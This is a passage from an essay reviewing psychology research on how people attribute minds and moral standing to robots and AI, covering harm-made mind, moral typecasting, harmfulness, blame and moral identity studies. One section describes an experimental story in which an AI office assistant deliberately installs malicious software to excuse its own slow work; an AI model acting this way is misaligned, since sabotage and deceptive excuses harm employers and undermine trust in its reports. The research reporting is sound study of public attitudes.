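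This supports step 2, since people's moral choices changed when the researchers changed what they believed about the robot's mind. But the description gave the robot both thought and feeling, so either could have caused the change. A 2019 experiment by Lee and colleagues, summarised by Ladak, Harris and Anthis, helps separate the two. People gave a robot more moral consideration when it was described as able to feel, but describing it as able to think and reflect made no difference.

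The results from these stories may not apply to real robots, because Nijssen's participants read that the robot had pain and emotions, and no manufacturer can credibly tell its customers that. More realistically, a robot only displays emotion, and people must decide for themselves whether it feels any. The results in that case are less clear.

### Does the robot's shape matter?

In the conjoint experiment, a human-like body added 9.3 points compared with a robot-like one. Ladak, Harris and Anthis also report that *I saw it on YouTube* (Küster and colleagues, 2020) found that people thought it worse to harm a humanoid robot than an animal-shaped one. Nijssen told IO+, in *A ‘sweet’ robot?*, that adults are more inclined to save a robot that looks human, but that a human look made them distrust it when they needed saving themselves. Children in Nijssen's experiments shared more stickers with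 a robot they thought was acting like a human, whatever it looked like.

Banks (2025), in *Perceptions of Moral Patiency Across Social Robot Morphologies*, found much less. The data came from an earlier study in which 465 people wrote 1,395 stories about how humans might treat a robot well or badly. Each person first watched a video of a mechanical, humanoid or spider-shaped robot named Ray, according to *Perceived Moral Patiency of Social Robots* (Estrella, 2024), a student poster that Banks supervised. The stories covered 12 moral themes, and Banks searched them for 36 ways of treating a robot as a moral patient.

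Two of the 36 differed by the robot's shape. Writers were most likely to have people give up resources to the robot when it was a spider, which Banks suspects was a way of keeping their distance from it. They were most likely to have robots designed to be free when the robot was humanoid, perhaps because people want a robot like themselves to have what they value in their own lives. Neither difference is strong evidence, because about two of 36 comparisons would differ by chance at the usual threshold of one in twenty.

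The difference in tasks probably explains some of the disagreement. Banks's writers each saw one robot, and the instructions asked them to imagine someone treating it morally or immorally. Those instructions assume that the robot can be treated rightly or wrongly, whether it is a humanoid or a metal box on wheels. Participants in the conjoint experiment saw two beings side by side and had to find a reason to prefer one. Comparison brings out differences that people might ignore if they saw either robot alone. In the research on mind perception, it also changed which mental capacities seemed to belong together.

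A human shape can also affect people's sympathy for a robot without making the robot attractive. *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025), a paper on reactions to robot abuse, reports that the unease people feel at machines that look almost human was associated with stronger impulses to protect the robot.

### The harm-made mind

All of this assumes that people form a view of a robot's mind before they decide how anyone may treat it. Ward, Olsen and Wegner (2013), in *The Harm-Made Mind*, argued that the order can be reversed. In four experiments, people saw more mind in a patient in a vegetative state, a robot or a corpse when they read that someone had deliberately harmed it.

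Live Science's *Don't Hurt That Robot! How Morality Muddles Perception of a Mind* describes the first story, about Ann, a permanently unconscious patient who depends on a nurse. One group read that the nurse looked after Ann properly. The other read that the nurse unplugged Ann's food supply every night, hoping to collect money after Ann's death. The second group thought Ann was more aware and more able to feel pain, although both groups had learned that she could feel none.

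The robot story is about George, a complex social robot, and George's caretaker, Dr Richardson. In one version, Dr Richardson regularly re-oils George's circuits. In the other, he stabs a scalpel into George's sensors because he envies the robot's creator. Readers of the stabbing version thought George was more conscious. In a fifth experiment, about a healthy woman named Sharon, people who read that her boss abused her instead saw less mind in her.

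Ward, Olsen and Wegner explain the first four results by saying that readers apply a mental template in which an agent makes a patient suffer. If a story has an obvious villain but nobody who can suffer, readers give the victim a mind. Sharon already had a mind, so readers didn't need to give her one. Perhaps seeing a little less mind in her made the abuse easier to accept.

### Two attempts to repeat it

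The original description of George mentioned "surprising emotional capabilities", including showing fear, which might have led readers to see the robot as a victim. Wieringa, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, therefore repeated the experiment with two versions of George. One could detect and show emotions, and the other explicitly could not. They ran this twice, with 429 and then 677 people. In the second experiment, they also made Dr Richardson the robot's creator, who harms it out of boredom, so that readers would not see the creator as the real victim.

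Participants rated their agreement that George could feel pain from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

| Average rating of George's capacity for pain | Oiled | Stabbed |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, without emotional abilities | 1.84 | 2.09 |
| Experiment 1, with emotional abilities | 2.61 | 2.95 |
| Experiment 2, without emotional abilities | 1.34 | 1.57 |
| Experiment 2, with emotional abilities | 2.14 | 2.73 |

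Stabbing raised the ratings in every row by between about a quarter and three fifths of a point, so the harm-made mind effect is real, at least for pain, but small. Every average stayed on the disagree side of the scale. Describing George as having emotional abilities raised the ratings more, by 0.8 points or more. Harm did not have a reliably stronger effect when George was described as having emotions, which suggests that the original description of George had not created the effect.

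Wieringa and colleagues also measured how much mind people saw in the robot overall, averaging 18 capacities such as fear and planning. Surprisingly, stabbing the robot made no reliable difference to that average in either experiment. The researchers then split the effect of harm into two parts. Harm raised perceived pain, and people who saw more pain saw more mind generally, which added 0.13 points to the average in the first experiment and 0.20 in the second. The rest of harm's effect, apart from pain, subtracted 0.18 and 0.21. The two parts nearly cancelled out, leaving total effects of −0.05 and −0.01.

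Wieringa and colleagues conclude that people both humanise and dehumanise a robot when someone hurts it. Readers might play down the robot's mind to excuse the harm, as meat-eaters sometimes do with animals. Or they might feel a quick pang of sympathy and then reason themselves out of it. They might also deny the robot a mind because the idea of a robot with feelings unsettles them.

The negative "direct effect" could also appear without any dehumanising, because it comes from comparing readers who gave George the same pain rating. Suppose two people both answered 3. The first had read about oiling, which gave her no reason to raise her rating, so she is probably someone who sees minds in machines easily. The second had read about the stabbing, which might have raised his rating from 2. She will tend to give George more mind in general than he does, even if the stabbing made nobody think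 less of the robot. This may not explain the whole effect, but the safer conclusion is that harm made people slightly less sure that George feels no pain and barely changed how much mind they saw in him overall.

Participants in the same experiments also rated Dr Richardson's conduct from 1 (extremely wrong) to 7 (extremely right). Stabbing averaged 2.33 in the first experiment and 2.72 in the second, and oiling averaged about 5.1 in both. Whether George had emotional abilities made no reliable difference to how wrong the stabbing seemed, which is harder to reconcile with step 2. The averages differed in the expected direction both times, so there may be a small effect, but it was far smaller than we would expect from the change in perceived pain.

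People apparently had other reasons for condemning Dr Richardson. The main one may have been his character. Participants who read about the stabbing thought him much less helpful and caring in general, which points to indirect concern. Damage to someone else's property cannot be the main reason, because in the second experiment he had built the robot himself.

### A wound without a villain

If people give a victim a mind in order to complete a moral scene, they should do so only when the scene includes a wrongdoer. Küster and Swiderska (2020) varied injury and intention separately in *Seeing the mind of robots*. Each of their 253 participants saw one picture of a human or robotic face, with or without a burn, and a hand holding either a taser or a flower towards it.

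The burn increased how much mind people perceived, but the taser did not. Average ratings of mind were 2.28 with the burn and 2.00 without it for the robot with the taser, and 2.42 and 2.26 for the robot with the flower. People also attributed more mind to the human face when it was burned, which does not fit the earlier result for Sharon. Küster and Swiderska found that perceived pain and participants' own empathy each explained part of the burn's effect. A simpler explanation than the template theory would be enough here, namely that a wound looks painful and people respond to it before asking who is to blame.

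Their moral ratings also suggest that a threat to a robot may trouble people little. On a scale from 1 (definitely wrong) to 7 (definitely right), the average rating was 2.29 for pointing a taser at the human and 3.63 for pointing it at the robot, which is close to the neutral midpoint.

### Repairing a robot

Helping a robot might also lead people to see a mind in it. Tanibe, Hashimoto and Karasawa (2017), in *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it*, asked 129 people in Japan to imagine that a relative's humanlike housework robot, HK-12, had broken down. In half of the stories, either the participant or the relative repaired the robot, and in the other half, one of them moved it to the next room.

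People who imagined repairing HK-12 themselves thought it more capable of feeling pleasure than people who imagined moving it. They also agreed more with statements about its moral rights, such as that it deserved protection from harm or that throwing it away would be morally wrong. They were more reluctant to throw it away, but no more reluctant to hit it with a bat. When people imagined the relative repairing it instead, none of these answers changed reliably.

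Tanibe and colleagues found that perceived pleasure accounted statistically for the effects of helping the robot on moral rights and on willingness to throw it away. On this account, helping led people to see the robot as capable of pleasure, and that perception led them to grant it more. Perceived feeling would then contribute to moral standing even where something else came first. The evidence is thin, because each version of the story had only about 32 participants, mostly young acquaintances of the researchers and their assistants, and the overall test of whether it mattered who did the repair fell just short of statistical significance for moral rights. People who have just mended a washing machine are also slow to throw it out. The same tendency could explain the reluctance to throw out HK-12, but not why people saw it as more capable of pleasure.

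Participants' personalities mattered at least as consistently as the story did. Those who scored higher on a callousness questionnaire thought HK-12 was less capable of pleasure and granted it fewer moral rights.

### What becomes of step 2

The experiments by Nijssen and by Lee support step 2, because telling people that a robot feels made them treat it better. The conjoint experiment also supports it, if expressing emotion counts as a sign of feeling. George is the main counterexample, because giving him emotional abilities led people to attribute more pain to him but hardly changed their verdict on Dr Richardson.

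The two sets of results are compatible if people consider how much a robot seems to feel when deciding which robot to spare, or what to give up for it, but condemn someone who stabs a robot for fun even if they think it feels nothing. A gratuitous attack looks bad whatever the victim is. Testing step 2 therefore requires a case where someone has a decent reason to harm the robot, such as saving people. Perceived feeling did make a difference in that kind of case.

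The reverse influence makes surveys harder to interpret but is less of a threat to the argument. Part of the link that Ladak and colleagues found between the perceived experience and moral patiency of AI systems could have come from people who already felt that harming a machine would be wrong and so credited it with some feeling. Judging by George, that part is probably modest. Still, as far as this problem goes, a survey correlation is best treated as an upper estimate of how much perceived feeling contributes to moral concern.

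A more accurate version of step 2 would be that seeing more feeling in a robot tends to make people less willing to sacrifice it, and that wronging or helping a robot can also make people see slightly more feeling in it. The original argument still holds, but without the assumption that people who see no feeling in a robot won't object to how anyone treats it.

### Putting a price on a machine's pictures

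Gunkel and Coeckelbergh's social-relational view focuses on how people encounter and value a machine rather than on the machine's mind. In *On the Social-Relational Moral Standing of AI*, Lima, Zhunis and colleagues (2021) tested a version of this view with a program that generates paintings. They chose art because it is a social practice in which critics, buyers and galleries help decide what counts as art and who counts as an artist.

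In their first study, 140 people looked at ten of the program's pictures and said what each was worth, up to $10,000. They also rated the program's mental capacities from 0 to 4. Half gave these ratings before seeing the pictures and half after, so any difference would show the effect of encountering the program's work. This design follows Gunkel's idea that moral status arises in the encounter.

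Seeing the pictures did not reliably change ratings of the program's capacity to feel (0.25 before, 0.42 after) or its mental agency (1.97 before, 1.74 after). People who had seen the pictures rated the program somewhat higher for creating and experiencing art, but these differences disappeared once the analysis controlled for how much each person thought the pictures were worth.

The order of the tasks affected the prices much more clearly. People who first answered questions about the program's mind valued its pictures at $2,149 on average, compared with $3,244 for those who priced them first. Thinking about whether the program could feel or plan apparently made its work seem less valuable. This is nearly the reverse of what the relational view leads us to expect, since here beliefs about the machine's inner properties shaped the encounter.

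The second study, with 263 people, tested Coeckelbergh's suggestion that a machine might gain indirect standing because humans value it. Participants priced each picture, saw what other people had supposedly said it was worth, and could then change their answer. One group saw valuations three times higher than the real ones, another saw valuations three times lower, and two groups saw the real ones. One of those last two groups had rated the program before seeing any pictures.

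This study also measured moral standing directly, by asking how far the program "deserves protection", "can have rights" or "is more than just a tool", along with three similar items. The inflated valuations made people raise their own prices but did not raise the program's moral standing, which averaged 1.17 out of 4 overall and did not differ reliably between the groups. The only mental rating that differed was mental agency, which was lower, not higher, among people who saw inflated valuations (1.31) than among those who had rated the program before seeing the pictures (1.86).

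This is evidence against the idea that any sort of valuing is enough, but only weak evidence against the relational view. Lima and colleagues acknowledge that looking at pictures may not resemble the social encounters that the two philosophers have in mind. Coeckelbergh writes about people who have become attached to a robot and feel empathy for it, and a stranger's opinion that a landscape is worth $9,000 creates neither attachment nor empathy. In practice, the study also tested only the effect of overvaluing, because people who saw the low valuations changed their prices by about as much as people who saw the real ones.

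Closer relationships with robots seem to matter. Ladak, Harris and Anthis cite a study in which users of the chatbot Replika felt guilty about causing its "death" by deleting the app. Küster and Swiderska mention soldiers who became strongly attached to their mine-clearing robots and were upset to see one torn apart. Wieringa and colleagues describe an experiment in which people hesitated longer to hit a bug-shaped robot with a hammer after reading a story about its preferences and experiences. These examples don't clearly separate the effect of closeness from the effect of believing that the robot has feelings. The story makes the robot more familiar but also describes it as having feelings, and Replika presents itself as a friend with emotions. The soldiers' case comes nearest to separating the two effects because a mine-clearing robot gives little sign of feeling anything, but nobody seems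 to have asked the soldiers what they thought it felt.

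## Whether being a moral agent helps a robot's claim

In Ladak and colleagues' conjoint experiment, acting on moral judgments was among the features that most increased people's desire to spare a machine from harm. This result is hard to reconcile with moral typecasting, the hypothesis that the more people see a being as a moral agent, the less they see it as a moral patient.

Suppose a resident's son tells a care robot in a nursing home to give his mother a double dose of sedative so that she'll stop ringing for the nurses. The robot refuses because it judges that this would harm her. The son loses his temper and hits the robot with a walking stick. Will the refusal make people object to the blow more, or less?

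### Two predictions about a disobedient robot

The typecasting answer runs as follows.

1. By refusing for a moral reason, the robot acts as a moral agent.
2. People who see a being as a moral agent see it as less able to feel pain or suffer wrong.
3. So they will mind the blow less than if the robot had only been standing in the corner.

Someone who bases rights on personhood would expect nearly the opposite.

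1. By refusing, the robot shows that it can recognise a moral alternative and act on it.
2. People grant rights to beings that can do this, whether or not those beings feel pain.
3. So they will grant the robot more rights than if it had only been standing in the corner.

The two conclusions conflict only over protection from harm, which most of the experiments measure. Typecasting is about suffering, so it bears mainly on that protection. Personhood also supports rights over one's own life, such as a right to refuse an order. Someone could think the robot hardly needs protecting from a walking stick and still object if the nursing home wiped its memory for disobeying.

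### The evidence from human cases

In *Moral Typecasting*, Gray and Wegner (2009) reasoned that a moral act usually involves two parties, such as a thief and a victim. They argued that people get used to sorting others into one role or the other, and then keep seeing them in that role.

One of their experiments closely resembles the robot's refusal. Fifty people read about Jeffrey and Michael, whose new chief executive plans to scrap the company's green policies for profit. Jeffrey walks out of the meeting in protest, and Michael follows him. Participants thought Jeffrey deserved more praise. They then read that both men had an accident with scalding coffee, and rated who felt more pain, from 1 (definitely Michael) through 4 (can't decide) to 7 (definitely Jeffrey). The average was 3.16, so on average people thought Jeffrey felt less pain. Another 42 people read a version in which Jeffrey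 took the lead in pushing polluting policies and Michael followed. Their average was 3.64, a smaller effect in the same direction.

Beliefs about a person's sensitivity to pain also affected judgments of their responsibility. When 78 people read that Michael and Jeffrey had stolen a car together, and that Michael was genetically more sensitive to pain, they held Jeffrey slightly more responsible.

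People seem to attribute less pain to moral agents because of their moral agency, and not because they assume that anyone who takes the lead is tough. Gray and Wegner had 103 people read a story in which Jeffrey talked Michael into either leaving a restaurant without paying or booking particular flights. Readers thought Jeffrey acted more intentionally than Michael in both versions. When the two men later tripped and scraped their hands, readers thought Jeffrey felt less pain than Michael only in the restaurant version. They rated Jeffrey's pain at 3.47 in that version and 4.09 in the flights version.

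In one experiment, 82 people divided imaginary pills between pairs of characters. The pills caused a few minutes of either pain or pleasure. Participants gave the most pain to the serial killer Ted Bundy, but they also gave Mother Teresa and the Dalai Lama more pain and less pleasure than a schoolteacher and a radiology technician. One participant said of the Dalai Lama, "With all he's done, I figure he can take ..." If people think about robots in this way, admiring the care robot for refusing could make them worry less about the blow.

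These results should be discounted somewhat. The instructions for the pill task reminded participants that some people may be more sensitive than others, which hints at the expected answer. Most of the experiments also asked participants to compare two people, and Gray and Wegner acknowledge that some effects were harder to detect without a comparison. Participants asked whether Jeffrey or Michael felt the coffee more may base their answer on Jeffrey having led a protest because it is the only difference they know about.

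All the characters were also human, which may matter more than the details of the method, since nobody doubts that Jeffrey can feel pain. Gray and Wegner point out that the 2007 mind survey's two dimensions, experience and mental agency, can equally well be described as the total amount of mind and the balance between feeling and acting. Ordinary adults all have plenty of mind, so they differ mostly in the balance. With a robot, the amount of mind is itself in question. A robot that refuses to do something on moral grounds might convince people that it has a mind at all, and they might then see it as having both more moral agency and more patiency.

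### Robots that attack and robots that help

In *Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents*, Swiderska and Küster (2020) tested typecasting with robots as the wrongdoers. In their first experiment, 125 people read about an old man who trips while walking. His caregiver robot either attacks him or fails to support him. People saw less mental agency and consciousness in the attacker, but no reliable difference in experience. In the third experiment, 129 people watched an animation in which a robot or a human either kicked an elderly man in the back or ran to help him as he fell. The attackers scored lower than the helpers on experience, mental agency and consciousness, with much the same pattern for robots and humans.

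Swiderska and Küster conclude that people dehumanise a harmful robot, much as they dehumanise criminals, instead of typecasting it as an agent. This conclusion is slightly premature, because their measure of mental agency included understanding right from wrong, and a robot that attacks a pensioner will score low on that. Typecasting also predicts that people will attribute little experience to good and bad agents alike, so comparing an attacker with a helper doesn't test it well. Comparing a robot that does something moral with one that does nothing would be a better test.

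Their second experiment allows that comparison. Each of 112 people saw one picture of a robot beside an old man who was about to fall. The robot attacked him with a club, stretched out its arms towards him, or did not react. On a seven-point scale, the helpful robot averaged 3.39 for experience, the attacker 2.67 and the unresponsive robot 2.42. Under typecasting, the helper should seem less able to feel than the unresponsive robot, but it seemed more able. One picture is weak evidence, though, and Swiderska and Küster note that the helpful robot's expression may have looked like fear for the falling man.

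Two other results are similar. In an online experiment in which people reacted to humans treating a robot well or badly, those who saw more moral agency in the robot also saw more moral patiency in it, however the humans treated it. In Ladak and colleagues' ratings of real AI systems, the self-driving car ranked first for moral agency and among the top four for moral patiency. Neither result shows that moral agency causes concern, because some people may attribute more of every quality to machines. But both relations are positive, and we would expect negative ones if typecasting strongly shaped how people see robots.

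Küster et al. tested this more indirectly, using online videos that showed the humanoid robot Atlas and the dog-like Spot either demonstrating their abilities or being hit or kicked by a person. The typecasting hypothesis predicts that a victim will seem less of an agent, but the abuse made no reliable difference to how much mental agency viewers saw in the robots. Viewers attributed more mind to Spot overall, yet thought the abused Atlas deserved more compassion and protection than the abused Spot. The study varied what people did to the robots, not how morally the robots behaved, so it provides little evidence about how people would view a robot that refuses an order.

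### Harmfulness as a separate factor

A being's disposition may matter apart from its feelings and abilities. In four studies of animals, Piazza, Landy and Goodwin (2014), in *Cruel nature*, found that people grant less moral standing to a harmful creature, however intelligent or sensitive to pain they think it is. They argue that harmfulness counts at least as much as either of those traits. According to *Cruel Nature*, Faunalytics' summary of the research, two of the studies concerned a stray dog in the participant's neighbourhood. A harmful disposition lowered the dog's standing, but the power to act on it did not. Piazza and colleagues trace the effect mainly to concern for human welfare.

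Most people are sure that dogs feel pain, so these results count against the idea that a being's moral standing depends only on whether people think it can feel. A robot that people think is dangerous could lose standing even among those who believe it suffers.

Harmfulness also lowers the moral standing of companies. Khamitov, Rotman and Piazza (2016), in *Perceiving the agency of harmful agents*, told 98 people about an invented cigarette company, Initrode, whose cigarettes were either harsh and caused more lung cancer or light and caused less. The company's moral standing averaged 4.07 out of 7 with the harsh cigarettes and 4.81 with the light ones. People don't think of a company as able to feel pain, so Initrode probably didn't lose standing because it seemed less sensitive.

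Khamitov and colleagues found a larger drop for a man named John. Sixty people read that he mugs strangers, works in retail, or volunteers for charity at night. His average rating for standing was 4.02 as a mugger, 5.89 as a shop worker and 6.12 as a volunteer. For mental agency, it was 3.35 as a mugger, 5.06 as a shop worker and 5.95 as a volunteer. Khamitov and colleagues argue that people infer from senseless cruelty that someone lacks reason or self-control, and then grant that person less standing. That may be right, but the data fit just as well if people first condemn John and then rate him low on everything.

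The three accounts make different predictions about the care robot, compared with a robot that does nothing.

| | Refuses the order, to protect the resident | Attacks the resident |
|---|---|---|
| Moral typecasting | People protect it less | People protect it less |
| Personhood | People grant it more rights | People grant it more rights, though it may forfeit some |
| Harmfulness | People protect it as much or more | People protect it less |

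Typecasting and harmfulness both predict that people will have less moral concern for a robot that behaves badly, so telling them apart requires looking at good behavior. The evidence on well-behaved machines goes against typecasting, but it doesn't settle whether people value a moral robot as a person or merely as a safe machine. The conjoint experiment leaves the same question open, because cooperating with humans also increased moral concern for the machine.

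People can also disagree about whether a robot is harmful. The resident sees the robot that refuses as a protector. Her son may see a machine that overrules people when it thinks it knows better, and many others might agree with him. If Piazza and colleagues are right that the main worry is human welfare, the same refusal could raise the robot's standing with some people and lower it with others, even if they all agreed that it was a moral agent.

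### One machine's conduct and the standing of all

People may also hold one robot's bad behaviour against other robots. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024), in *The AI Double Standard*, wrote a story about an office assistant that deliberately downloads malicious software onto company equipment to have an excuse for falling behind. In the neutral version, the assistant downloads ordinary software and continues working. In their second experiment, 684 American participants read about an assistant named Ezal, described to half of them as a human and to the other half as an AI.

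Everyone then rated how much Ezal, AIs in general and humans in general deserved moral concern, on items such as whether they "deserve to be treated with respect". The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Perceived moral patiency | After ordinary work | After sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Ezal as an AI | 4.89 | 3.64 |
| AIs in general | 4.28 | 3.65 |
| Ezal as a human | 6.45 | 4.76 |
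| Humans in general | 6.59 | 6.34 (not a reliable change) |

A bad act lowers perceived patiency, not just trust or liking. The human Ezal's perceived patiency fell more than the AI's, but the double standard appeared in how people judged the rest of each group. One AI's sabotage lowered the perceived patiency of AIs in general by about half as much as it lowered the culprit's, while the human's sabotage barely changed how people saw humans in general.

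Their first experiment, with about 720 people, qualifies this. It concerned an unnamed chatbot or human assistant, and participants rated assistants of the same kind. One assistant's sabotage lowered the standing of chatbot assistants from 3.82 to 3.45 and of human assistants from 5.89 to 5.53, nearly the same amount. People also generalise about humans, then, if the group is narrow enough. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as a narrow group of similar things but know from experience how much humans vary.

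Judging other AI systems by one system's sabotage may be fairly sensible as a view about risk. AI systems often share software, so sabotage by one is better evidence about the next than a clerk's sabotage is about humans in general. It is much less clear why one system's sabotage should affect what the others are owed. The choice of survey items may partly explain the result. People readily withdraw respect from a wrongdoer, and from anyone who resembles the wrongdoer, without deciding that these people can't be wronged. A question about protection from abuse might have produced a smaller drop.

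Typecasting could explain the sabotage results, because the act made Ezal look like a bad moral agent. But Manoli and colleagues measured expected good and bad conduct separately, and Ezal's rating for good conduct fell from 4.71 to 3.16, along with its patiency. Ezal never did anything admirable in their experiments, so we can't tell from them whether a good deed would also lower its patiency.

### Who gets the blame

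The Ezal experiments measured how people expect an AI to behave, whereas blame concerns something already done and usually has to be shared among the machine and the people behind it. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo (2024) gave 180 people stories based on real incidents, such as photo software that labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas, and asked them to divide responsibility for each among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. On average, they assigned about 8 percent to the AI, 40 percent to the programmer and 35 percent to the company.

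People who saw more mind in the AI blamed it more and the company less. In a statistical model that included both perceived experience and perceived mental agency, each extra point of experience on a seven-point scale went with about 4 percentage points more responsibility for the AI, and each point of agency with only about 1. Typecasting predicts that more perceived experience should mean less responsibility, as when people held pain-sensitive Michael less responsible for the stolen car. Average ratings of the AI's experience were very low, so the pattern may come from a few people who see machines as humanlike in every way. We would expect this if people judge a machine mainly by how much mind it seems to have overall.

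Two experiments gave the AI a personality. In one, an AI that distributed vaccines was described as Tay, a tall 30-year-old man who likes hiking and has a dog. Participants rated each party's fault separately, from 1 to 7. Tay averaged 3.03, and the same program without the description averaged 2.36. Describing the AI as Tay did not reduce the company's blame, which averaged 6.04 with the description and 5.63 without, though this difference was not reliable. In the other experiment, 101 people again divided up 100 percent of the responsibility, for showing violent videos to a small child. An AI called Tony, who plays the guitar, got 10 percent, and the plain algorithm got 6. The company's share was 23 percent with Tony and 29 percent without.

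Blame for the AI increased in all three studies, but blame shifted away from the company only when the shares had to add up to 100, so that more for one party meant less for another. The statistical tests in the last experiment were also one-sided, counting only a difference in the predicted direction. The results for both Tony and the company would have missed the usual threshold in a two-sided test. Joo also advises caution. Companies could perhaps use a humanlike AI as a scapegoat, but people blamed all the parties when they were free to do so.

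Joo didn't ask whether Tay or Tony deserved protection, so the experiments cannot show whether people who blame an AI also want to protect it. Other evidence suggests that people who think a robot is capable of moral conduct seem somewhat more inclined to protect it, while people who have just read about its misconduct are less inclined to. Blaming a robot means judging both that it was responsible and that it behaved badly, so the two effects may largely cancel out. How much Nguyen and colleagues' mock jurors blamed AI systems was almost unrelated to how much they thought AI could feel.

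### Punishing a robot without granting it rights

A person can consistently blame a robot and deny it rights. Blame implies that the robot failed in a duty, whereas a right against abuse implies that other people have duties to the robot. Babies have rights but no duties, while slave codes in the American South punished enslaved people for crimes and denied them almost every right. That history is a reason to be cautious about interpreting people's willingness to hold robots responsible as a first step towards respecting them.

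A robot's low moral standing can even make it easier to blame. Joo observes that accusing a person is risky because the person may be innocent and would suffer from the criticism and punishment, whereas an AI would not. If robots had a right to a fair hearing, people would have to take more care in blaming them. People may therefore be willing to blame machines partly because they don't think a machine can be treated unfairly.

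Whether punishing a robot supports its claim to rights also depends on what the punishment is for. Switching off the care robot, or making an insurance fund pay for its mistakes, can protect and compensate people whether or not the robot feels anything. The European Parliament's proposal for electronic persons was about this kind of responsibility. Retribution, however, requires an offender with something to lose. Someone who wants a robot to suffer for what it did must believe that it can suffer, and so sees it as a moral patient in at least that respect, but may also be the least likely to want it protected.

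## Moral identity and the people who include robots

Two people could agree about what the care robot feels and why it refused the order, yet disagree about whether the son wronged it by hitting it. One might care more about being a good person, which psychologists call a stronger moral identity, or might have a wider moral circle. These are different traits, even though kind people often seem kind to everyone. A devoted nurse, for example, can care a great deal about being compassionate and never consider whether compassion applies to a machine.

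### Why people don't always do what they think is right

The idea of moral identity began as an attempt to explain why people don't always do what they think is right. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's influential theory holds that people with more sophisticated moral reasoning are more likely to act morally, but someone who can explain why they ought to return a lost wallet may still keep it. In the 1980s the psychologist Augusto Blasi argued that moral judgments lead to action when being moral is part of how someone sees themselves. Such a person feels responsible for doing what is right, and would feel untrue to themselves if they didn't.

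Aquino and Reed (2002), in *The Self-Importance of Moral Identity*, turned this idea into a questionnaire. They assumed, following Blasi, that being moral is central to some people's view of themselves and marginal to others', and that people differ in what they think being moral involves. One person may think first of compassion, for example, and another of fairness.

Aquino and Reed asked 228 business students to list the characteristics of a moral person, to find traits most people would recognise as moral. They kept the nine that at least 30 percent of the students mentioned: caring, compassionate, fair, friendly, generous, helpful, hardworking, honest and kind. People who take the questionnaire read this list, picture someone who has these traits, and rate ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

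Five statements, such as "I strongly desire to have these characteristics", measure the private part of moral identity, called internalization. The other five measure the public part, called symbolization, which is how far people's clothes, hobbies, reading, memberships and activities show others that they have these traits. *Having versus doing* (Gotowiec and van Mastrigt, 2019) sums up the two parts in its title.

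Each part's score is the average of its five answers. Two of the private statements are negative, such as "I would be ashamed to be a person who has these characteristics", so researchers reverse the answers to them. If someone answers 5, 5 and 4 to the positive private statements and 1 and 2 to the negative ones, the 1 and 2 become 5 and 4, and the private score is 4.6.

That would be a typical score. Among 347 business graduates, Aquino and Reed found an average of 4.6 for the private part and 3.1 for the public part. Nearly everyone wants, or claims to want, to be kind and honest, so the private score does little to distinguish a good person from a very good one. Both scores were also slightly higher among people who tend to present themselves favourably, with correlations of 0.18 for the private part and 0.26 for the public part. Bock and Tufte (2023) put this problem, social desirability,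 first among the limitations of existing measures of moral identity.

The private score seems to reflect more than self-flattery, though. Aquino and Reed had 124 students sort words on a computer as quickly as they could. This task tests how closely people associate moral traits with themselves, and it is harder to fake. Students with a stronger association had tended to get higher private scores a month earlier (a correlation of 0.33), but their public scores were not reliably higher.

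People's moral identity scores can shift within weeks. When 148 people took the questionnaire twice, four to six weeks apart, their private scores from the first and second rounds correlated at only 0.49 and their public scores at 0.71. Aquino and Reed conclude that moral identity becomes more or less important to people as their circumstances change. Some of the instability in the private score may arise because most people score near the top, where one slightly different answer can change someone's rank. Researchers still use both parts of the questionnaire, most recently to compare 67 countries in *Who Cares More About Having Moral Traits?* (2026).

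### From foreigners to robots

A strong moral identity might lead people to care about those outside their own group. *Moral Expansiveness* (Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues, 2016) cites a 2003 study by Reed and Aquino that linked moral identity to greater moral regard for out-groups, the groups a person doesn't belong to. One could extend this finding to robots.

1. People with a strong moral identity want to be caring and fair.
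2. Caring and fair people extend their concern to those whom others leave out.
3. Most people leave robots out.
4. So people with a strong moral identity will be more concerned about robots.

Step 2 is the weak point. People who come to care about foreigners already know that foreigners can suffer, so they only have to overcome indifference. But they may think a robot can't feel anything. None of the nine traits specifies whom one should be kind or fair to, so a person could get the highest possible score and still see nothing unkind in scrapping a robot. A strong moral identity could even turn someone against robot rights if they believe, as Bryson does, that robots would compete with humans for resources.

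A narrower prediction is more plausible: among people who already think that someone can wrong a robot, those with a strong moral identity should be more willing to act on that belief, for instance by objecting when a colleague kicks one. Moral identity would then strengthen concern for robots without creating it. A survey that measured only the overall correlation could miss this effect, because most people see robots as weak candidates for concern.

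### Measuring whom people count

Crimston and colleagues developed the Moral Expansiveness Scale to measure how far people's moral concern extends. Respondents place each of thirty entities in one of four zones. The entities include relatives, members of the respondent's own and other groups, stigmatised people, villains, animals, plants and parts of the natural environment. Those whose welfare the respondent feels obliged to protect go in the inner circle and score 3 points. Those of moderate concern go in the outer circle and score 2. Entities in the fringes score 1, and those outside the moral boundary score 0. Total scores can range from 0 to 90, and 117 Americans in the first study averaged 44.

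The total combines how many beings someone cares about with how much they care. A person who puts fifteen entities in the inner circle and leaves the other fifteen outside scores 45. A person who excludes nothing, placing fifteen in the outer circle and fifteen on the fringes, gets the same score.

The original scale does not include robots. Crimston and colleagues tried including objects such as rocks but removed them because most participants struggled to think about the moral standing of objects. People who think of a robot as an object may have the same difficulty.

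Caring about being good (moral identity) is at most weakly related to caring about more kinds of beings (moral expansiveness). Among 119 Americans, moral expansiveness correlated at 0.12 with private moral identity and 0.08 with public moral identity, and neither correlation differed reliably from zero. Among another 289, the correlations were 0.26 and 0.06. Even at 0.26, private moral identity accounts for only about 7 percent of the variation in moral expansiveness.

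The second group of participants also answered a question about self-sacrifice. They imagined that a dictator would kill every member of a group unless someone volunteered to die instead, and said how many members would have to be at risk before they would volunteer. The table shows how strongly their willingness to volunteer correlated with each scale.

| Who or what would be saved | Private moral identity | Moral expansiveness |
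|---|---|---|
| People from one's hometown | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| People from Africa | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| People with an intellectual disability | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Prisoners | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Chimpanzees | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Ants | −0.08 (not reliable) | 0.11 (not reliable) |
| Coral reefs | 0.02 (not reliable) | 0.23 |
| Redwood trees | −0.02 (not reliable) | 0.17 |

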